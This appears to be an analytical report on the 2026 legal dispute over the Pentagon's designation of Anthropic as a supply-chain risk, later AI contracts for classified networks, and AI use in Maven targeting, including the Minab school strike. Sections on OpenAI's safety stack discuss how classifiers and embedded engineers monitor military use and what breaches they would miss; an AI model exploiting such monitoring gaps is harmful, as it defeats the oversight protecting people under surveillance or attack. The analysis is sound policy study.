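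Lin held that due process entitled a domestic company with a large federal business to notice and a chance to respond before the government designated it a security risk, unless there was real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing. With advance notice, the company could quickly have corrected the department's mistake about remote access.

Lin also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which Lin read as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open arguments over contract terms. In Lin's view, asking questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

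The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which milder measures the department had considered, but the letters did not discuss this. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

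The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. Lin rejected one of the company's claims, that the president had acted without any constitutional authority, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. The department could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

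### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. In April its judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. They acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

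Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers, and relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a current overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

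Whether these facts amount to a supply chain risk depends on what "manipulate" and "deny" mean in the statute. Anthropic shapes Claude's design by training it to decline some tasks, and an officer who requests one of them cannot use that function. If "manipulate" simply means to control or alter, Anthropic has manipulated the product's design in a way that denies a function, whatever its motive. If the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come just before it in the statute, a vendor that tells its customers what its product will not do has not manipulated its design.

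The majority's result requires something close to the broader meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements about the law point to different threats. But the text of Section 4713 gives the majority some support, because it refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary". It also covers extracting data, which a supplier might do for ordinary commercial reasons.

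The problem with the broad meaning is that it could let the secretary designate almost any AI supplier. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict what its models will do. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to the models of companies that accepted the department's terms. If unpredictability and trained refusals are enough for a designation, the main protection left would be the requirement to consider less intrusive measures first.

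Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation in April, but at the May hearing she called it "a spectacular overreach", as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. In early June, the department refused Anthropic's request to reconsider, MLex reported.

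### Where the two rulings conflict

Both statutory rulings can be right, because the two laws use different words. Anthropic could be a "person" that might "manipulate" a product under one law without being an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system under the other.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging decisions that Hegseth made on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Part of the difference is that Lin reviewed the whole campaign, including the president's government-wide ban and the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors, and treated it as a single act of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

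The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events, most clearly from the overseas operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about Claude's use in it. The D.C. Circuit thought this gave the department reason to doubt that Claude would be available. The Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object. Judges who defer to the military on security will give weight to the doubt itself, but Lin wanted evidence that it was reasonable.

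The September ruling kept in place a division between Pentagon work and other work that had applied to Anthropic since the spring. After the first court orders, MeriTalk reported that the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep working with it. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

### Should a vendor be able to set limits?

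Both sides accept that the department may refuse to buy a model that comes with conditions. They disagree over whether a vendor's conditions are something to negotiate or a threat to security.

The government first argues that Congress, the president and the courts should set the limits on military use, since they already decide which weapons and kinds of surveillance are legal. Voters can remove the politicians among them, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander's options would depend on private policies that might change with each new chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument after the April order in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

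The limits also raise a practical military concern. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If drones were closing on a warship, the crew would have only seconds to decide whether letting an AI system direct its guns faster than people could counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", a question lawyers could debate for weeks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal, presses this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses, though he agrees with Lin that courts must be able to review claims of national security.

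This is a good reason to buy a different model but a weaker one to declare the supplier a security risk, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch vendors. The department answered that ending its own contracts would leave Claude in products it buys from other companies. Lin was unconvinced, because Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem and ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the concern is real when the department buys through integrators, because it may not always know which model it is using.

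Anthropic bases its case on what a developer knows about its own product. In an email of January 15, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. An engine maker can forbid customers to run its engine above a certain speed without claiming authority over where they travel. On this view, a limit on autonomous weapons reflects the models' reliability, and the company could lift it when the models improve.

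The argument from expertise works less well for surveillance. Claude may well collect more information than its user intended, which is a technical failing. But Amodei also believed that the law had fallen behind the technology. That is a political judgement, and the government's point about elections is strongest there. A test of lawfulness also protects people least in surveillance, because government lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows, and the people being watched rarely find out and so can't challenge it in court. A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a statute, but Congress has not passed one on this use of AI.

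Anthropic also argues that suppliers should be free to refuse contract terms. If the department can exclude a company from its whole supply chain for refusing one, every supplier negotiates under that threat. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting this argument in the appeal. One of the trade associations was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

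The D.C. Circuit's reasoning on free speech is plausible, because a buyer may normally insist on the terms it considers essential. Its reading of the statute is more troubling, because it treats a company that states its limits openly in a contract like the saboteur that both laws describe, who would hide them. A buyer who knows the limits can go elsewhere, and treating such companies like saboteurs gives vendors a reason to be less frank about what their models will refuse to do.

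The argument matters less for new contracts than it did in February. The department's January memorandum requires the all-lawful-uses term, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to deny vendors an off switch. A company that wants its own limits must now get an exception or give up the sale, and other suppliers have been willing to take Anthropic's place.

### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The petition, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), contends that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that section 4713 requires. Finally, it points to the conflict with Lin's ruling, which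 may help persuade the full court that the case is important enough to rehear.

Full courts grant few such requests, but this one has better prospects than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects it to take up Anthropic's case. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. The government had separately appealed against Lin's March injunction in the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, but that appeal had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

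In the meantime, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The September ruling does not require them to stop. If enough companies did so out of caution, they would bring about much of the boycott Hegseth announced in February, which the government's own lawyers later conceded had no legal basis.

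## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

When Hegseth announced the designation on February 27, Claude was the only frontier model running on the Defense Department's classified networks. Anthropic had been the first to put a model on them, through a partnership with the software contractor Palantir, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. The department almost immediately found other companies willing to accept its terms, but moving the work to their models took more than six months.

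### What OpenAI agreed to

On the evening of the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI signed an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement, which let the department extend the work to classified networks without a new round of bids. The next day, OpenAI published extracts from the agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it opposed the designation.

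Critics objected that OpenAI had given military officials too much power without oversight. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced extra wording on surveillance, according to AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026). NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that he admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The published terms, including the March 2 addition, are as follows.

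| Subject | Published term | Rules it cites |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Applicable law, operational requirements, established safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, which requires testing before deployment |
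| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take decisions that need a human's approval | The same laws and policies |
| Private information in intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333, department directives |
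| Domestic policing | None, except where the law allows it | Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA |

### Do the limits go beyond existing law?

The weapons clause adds almost nothing to the rules it cites. Senator Elizabeth Warren points out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that no law bars the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. The clause allows any weapon the directive permits, an exception that OpenAI's public red line does not include.

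OpenAI answers that the model runs only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on an "edge" device (hardware in the field, such as a drone), which the contract does not cover. Cloud-only deployment rules out a drone that carries the model and flies without a data link. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a connected weapon, and the only safeguard against that would be the written clause.

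The February and March texts differ a good deal on surveillance. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes legal experts who saw a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data, such as purchased location records. Under the February text, the department could have argued that monitoring with an approved purpose was not "unconstrained". The March text forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly covers purchased data. This is the only published limit that seems to bind the department beyond what the law clearly requires.

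The surveillance ban still has gaps. It applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as forbidding only what those laws forbid. It also covers only intentional surveillance. If analysts bought phone records to follow one suspected foreign agent in Virginia, and the model mapped the movements of everyone the agent passed, the department could say that it was tracking a foreigner and did not intend to collect Americans' data. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

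OpenAI said the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the department's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that officials think such surveillance is sometimes legal, since otherwise they would not have objected to banning it. Both accounts can be true if the department defines "mass domestic surveillance" narrowly, but the published extracts do not define the term.

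A State Department official described the contract as permitting "all lawful use". Law professor Alan Rozenshtein criticised the mixed messages in an interview summarised in University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). The contract's text supports the official's description at least as well as OpenAI's, because most of the restrictions restate the law.

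OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blogger's analysis of the clauses, replies that contract law does not usually work this way and that the department can rewrite many of the rules itself. The published wording favours the critics. Only Directive 3000.09 carries a date, and it appears in the sentence about testing. The clause that limits autonomous weapons refers to an undated "Department policy", so if Hegseth relaxed the policy, the department could argue that the limit had relaxed too.

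### Who would notice a breach, and what could they do?

OpenAI has more technical control on paper than Anthropic had. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that screens a model's prompts and answers. OpenAI says it can run and update the stack's classifiers, which are smaller models that flag or block forbidden uses. It also promised to send the government engineers with security clearances and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Anthropic's contract banned lethal autonomous warfare outright, but the company had no technical means of detecting a breach. OpenAI accepted weaker contract language in exchange for better means of enforcement. Its claim to have "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified work therefore depends on how well its safety stack and cleared staff can detect and prevent forbidden uses.

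Outsiders can check very little of this. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the February 27 amendment lets OpenAI engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one.

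Even a good classifier would miss some breaches. It can detect a prompt that asks for a strike plan, but it would have much more trouble determining whether a table of phone identifiers belongs to Americans, or whether a person really reviewed the target list. The embedded engineers might know these things, but their job is also to make the system useful to the officers they work with, and they could not lawfully publish classified evidence of misuse. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

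If OpenAI found a breach, its stated remedy is to terminate the contract. That would end its own sales without undoing the harm, and the published clauses give people under surveillance no way to enforce them. Termination has also become riskier since February. NSPM-11 is meant to prevent vendors from being able to switch off their systems, and even a classifier update that blocked a new category of military requests might count as a change requiring government approval. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, OpenAI would also have to consider whether the department might treat a withdrawal as a supply chain risk.

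The department also affirmed on March 2 that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This exclusion applies only to intelligence agencies. US Cyber Command, which attacks and defends networks, is a military command, and Poulson notes that its contract with OpenAI was active when the company announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, once led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The department's contract also keeps its clause on intelligence activities, which suggests that the parties expected other parts of the department to use the model for intelligence.

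### The clause about refusals

One of the released documents would undercut OpenAI's account if it is binding. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as designed for national security work and having "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document is a version of the contract labelled P00003, and that both sides signed a separate paper on February 6 recording OpenAI's agreement to a version with that label.

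OpenAI says the document was an earlier draft, and that it rejected the phrase and the department removed it. A department spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The government's handling of the request makes these claims hard to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final and the correct one would follow. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text.

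The two denials are specific, and the phrase may well be absent from the final contract, but the episode shows that the department asked for it. The request matters because a model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them where the vendor cannot monitor use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute read the phrase as "little or no safeguards on the model". It could also have a narrower meaning, since military planners need a model that will discuss weapons. Either way, if the model seldom refuses, nearly all the enforcement falls to OpenAI's classifiers and engineers. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" models, but it did not say how often a military version would refuse.

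### Google, and the eight companies of May 1

Google's agreement came in late April. The Chinese news portal Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency, reported that the agreement lets the military use Google's Gemini models in classified work for lawful purposes, but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The full terms were unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google secured firm prohibitions or, like OpenAI, conditional ones.

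A Google director resigned over the company's defence contracts, Collins reported in June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In October, the departure of two researchers from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, raised new questions about how Google oversees its military work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

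On May 1 the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early reports, such as one by the German broadcaster DW, left out Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that all eight companies will put their technology on networks at impact levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The announcement does not define level 7, which presumably covers systems classified above the secret ones at level 6.

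The list includes different kinds of supplier. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX sell frontier models, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run the clouds that host models, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. The announcement does not specify what each will provide, what the agreements are worth, or what limits any company obtained. Reflection is the most unusual choice because it is a start-up that builds open models but had not publicly released one when Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6.

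Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and why the department had picked Reflection. She also asked whether it had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. If it had, the claim that Anthropic's conditions were intolerable would look weaker. If all eight signed the same broad clause, no supplier on the list has much say over how the military uses its product. Warren gave Hegseth until July 20 to answer, but as a single senator she lacks Congress's power to demand the contracts.

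### GenAI.mil

Most of the department's staff access frontier models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified system. The department launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok soon afterwards, but dropped Claude because of the dispute. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026. All three models are cleared for impact level 5. The military edition of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling and reusable custom assistants for planning, logistics and paperwork such as travel forms.

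The department cites the portal's growth as evidence that its AI strategy works. By May 1, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, sending "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. That is very unlikely, because even 99 million prompts from 1.3 million people would average about 76 per person, or one every two days. The 1.5 million is probably the number of people who have ever logged in.

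Users disagree about how much the portal helps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official as saying that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another official, who pays privately for Claude, said that 20 minutes with it at home gets through work that takes four hours on government systems. That official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an inbox, or build agents on it. The department, however, says its personnel have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Access may vary between offices, or the department may count simple custom chatbots as agents.

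### Moving classified work off Claude

When the six-month phase-out of Claude began, the replacements were not ready. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts for classified networks, but Claude was still the only model running there in the weeks after the department declared Anthropic a security risk, according to the blogger Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in military operations in Iran, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

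On September 10, after the original six months had passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier and the rest was on track to finish by the end of September. He did not explain whether his estimate measured systems, users or tasks, and his forecast does not confirm that the department finished on schedule. The department had little reason to slow down, since the appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

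Michael now calls it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", and he has a point, whatever one thinks of the dispute. Any single supplier can fall behind its rivals, go bankrupt or raise its prices, and the leading model changes every few months. GenAI.mil had the same weakness, because it depended on Gemini alone for almost nine months.

The switch shows that a signed contract with a second company offers little protection in an emergency. The department had paid four companies for prototypes since the summer of 2025, and two of Anthropic's rivals had contracts for classified work by early March. It still needed more than six months to switch, because each model needs its own security approval and has to fit the software and habits built around the old one. To serve as a real backup, a second model must already be installed, and staff must have tried it on their own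 tasks. Keeping one available costs money even when nobody uses it, but losing a tool in the middle of a war would be much more damaging.

It is harder to establish whether the new models do the work as well. Michael said that users of Palantir's Maven system, which helps commanders handle intelligence and targets, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But Michael led the negotiations against Anthropic, and users were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a product that the department was phasing out. Speed and popularity are also poor measures of how often a model misreads an intelligence report. Warren asked the department what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. A buyer would need the results of such tests to choose between them.

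Having several suppliers means that analysts could turn to Gemini or Grok if OpenAI withdrew or fell behind. But one outage could still stop several models at once if they run in the same company's cloud. More suppliers also give the department more bargaining power, since it can replace any company that asks for limits. Warren cites a press report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

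## Maven: buying a model through an integrator

US commanders use the Maven Smart System to turn intelligence into targets. Its maker, the integrator Palantir, builds other companies' language models into it. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### From drone footage to strike plans

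The department launched Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief and a former head of the project, said at a public demonstration in March that people who watched screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things.

The software now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes. An analyst who sees a missile launcher in a satellite image can turn it into a "detection" and send it into a workflow with a few clicks. Maven then suggests which unit could strike it and with which munitions, and the user picks an option and acts on it in the same program. Stanley said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems, according to DefenseScoop's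 *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

Palantir can automate parts of this process to the point where a person only approves the target and the software handles the other steps between sensor and weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier gave that approval by phone or tablet. The trials are evidence of what the software can do, but they don't show how commanders used it in Iran.

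### Where the language model sits

Maven uses computer vision to look for objects in images and language models to process text. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, the computer vision was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old and don't cover the language models.

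The language model works mainly with documents. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when Maven used Claude, the model scanned and summarised relevant papers. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people at Palantir who said that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of its customised applications. Even a small component can matter if an officer reads its summary instead of the original reports.

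Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok have since replaced Claude in Maven. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), Stanley said in a sworn declaration in June that a government version of Grok supported missions "including targeting" and "intelligence". eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. The government filed the declaration to help defeat an environmental lawsuit against an xAI data centre, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok.

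### From a $480 million contract to a permanent programme

In May 2024 the department signed a five-year contract with Palantir that lets it order what it needs, up to a ceiling of $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected more demand.

On March 9, 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A programme with this status has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight calls this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

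The department wants Maven to grow quickly. The budget line that includes it was about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the department asked for more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to give more of its staff access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The one-year request for Maven exceeds the ceiling of the 2024 contract, even after that ceiling was raised. The department plans to ask for at least $1.9 billion for the budget line in each of the following four years.

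The funding covers software licences, engineers, cloud computing and outside developers who build applications on Maven. The budget description gives no separate figure for language models, so the public cannot see how much of the money reaches companies such as OpenAI.

Feinberg also moved the Maven contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Ithildin's *Palantir Technologies*, an online profile of the company, puts that agreement at up to $10 billion over ten years and says it merged 75 earlier contracts. Day-to-day management moved from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to CDAO. The agency also had to hand the role of authorising official, the person who accepts a system's security risks, to Emil Michael's research and engineering office. That office also helps run the transition, so it is now responsible both for spreading Maven quickly and for deciding whether it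 is secure enough.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Maven grew because people like it and it had little bureaucracy around it. She says the new status signals that the armed services should organise training and maintenance, but she worries that it could stifle the innovation that made the system popular. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir makes Maven the platform on which all other command software runs, it "would lock them in for a decade". The department has become less dependent on any one model since February, but it is growing more dependent on Palantir.

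### Who answers for what

Claude reached military users through three companies. Anthropic built the model, Amazon hosted it in its top secret cloud, and Palantir connected it to the department's data. None of the companies has published its contracts with the others, so any account of their duties is incomplete.

| Link | Whose terms apply | Who sees usage records | Who tests | Who answers for what |
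|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Its usage policy, passed on through its partners | Anthropic could not see the department's prompts | Anthropic tested the model before supplying it | The model's behaviour; its liability is not public |
| Cloud host (Amazon) | Its hosting contract and government security rules | Its access to prompts is not public | The host and the department tried out new versions | A secure, working service |
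| Integrator (Palantir) | Its contract with the department | Not public | Its tests of the model inside Maven are not public | Working software; it denies responsibility for the data |
| Military user | The law of war, department policy and orders | The department controls the classified systems | The department assesses security; other results are not public | The decision to strike |

Responsibility for an error is hardest to assign when every part of the system has worked as intended. Suppose an old database lists a clinic as a barracks. The model summarises the entry accurately, Maven puts it on the map, and an officer with 50 other targets to review approves it. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, so the department would have to plant outdated entries in a copy of the full system and measure how often the software and its users caught them. In his memorandum, Feinberg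 promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven, but the department has not published any results.

### What a direct contract changes

The department bought Claude both through Palantir and directly from Anthropic. Metz reports in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that it used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under the $200 million agreement of 2025.

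Under a direct contract, the department and the developer negotiate limits. The department can ask for test results, reports of failures or a model trained for its needs, and the developer can object if the department breaks the terms. But law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Metz that if the government broke its agreement with OpenAI, the company could at most stop its service and sue for damages.

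When a defence agency buys a model through an integrator, the agency and the model's developer normally have enforceable rights only against the integrator. If Claude gave bad answers in Maven, the department would complain to Palantir. If officers used Claude for something Anthropic forbade, Anthropic would have to complain to Palantir too, unless the contracts gave Anthropic some right against the department. Palantir might not want to enforce the restriction against its own customer.

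Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its products, whereas Anthropic restricted how the government used its models. Military planners worried that a Palantir tool might become unavailable in the middle of an operation because of a supplier's rule. They had some grounds for this, since Albergotti reports that in 2025 Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted to use its models for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

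The arrangement also led to a dispute with the Pentagon, which heard Palantir's interpretation of a conversation with Anthropic. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a routine meeting. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon, according to a senior defence official. Anthropic calls this account false and says it discussed only technical matters. This appears to be the exchange that the D.C. Circuit later cited as a reason to doubt that Claude would be available.

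Buying through an integrator makes it easier to replace a model. On March 12 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products would probably work with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). When Palantir switched models, officers kept the same maps, data and workflows. But a new model makes different mistakes, so the department needs to retest the combined system after each change.

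### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other reports put the death toll as high as 180. The school stood beside a military compound, on land that had once been part of it.

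The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks, ProPublica reports. President Trump blamed Iran on March 7 without offering evidence. Days later, a US official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026).

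As of November 26, more than three weeks after the midterm elections, the Pentagon had not released that investigation's findings. On May 19 the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, said the work was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterms, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

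### What officials and reporters blame

The fullest account of the investigation comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). US databases had listed the whole compound as a military site for years, but satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database.

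The department had also lost many of the people who might have caught the error. Hegseth had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-protection official reviewed the site before the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so staff had far less time than in earlier wars. They used Maven to do in minutes the vetting that had once taken hours. Some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record.

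Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign gave Albergotti a different emphasis in March, blaming the people who build target lists years in advance. They said AI might have found the school through an internet search or a close comparison of satellite images. They thought the compound was probably on a list Central Command had kept for decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike and could have asked for a computer-vision check if something looked wrong, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

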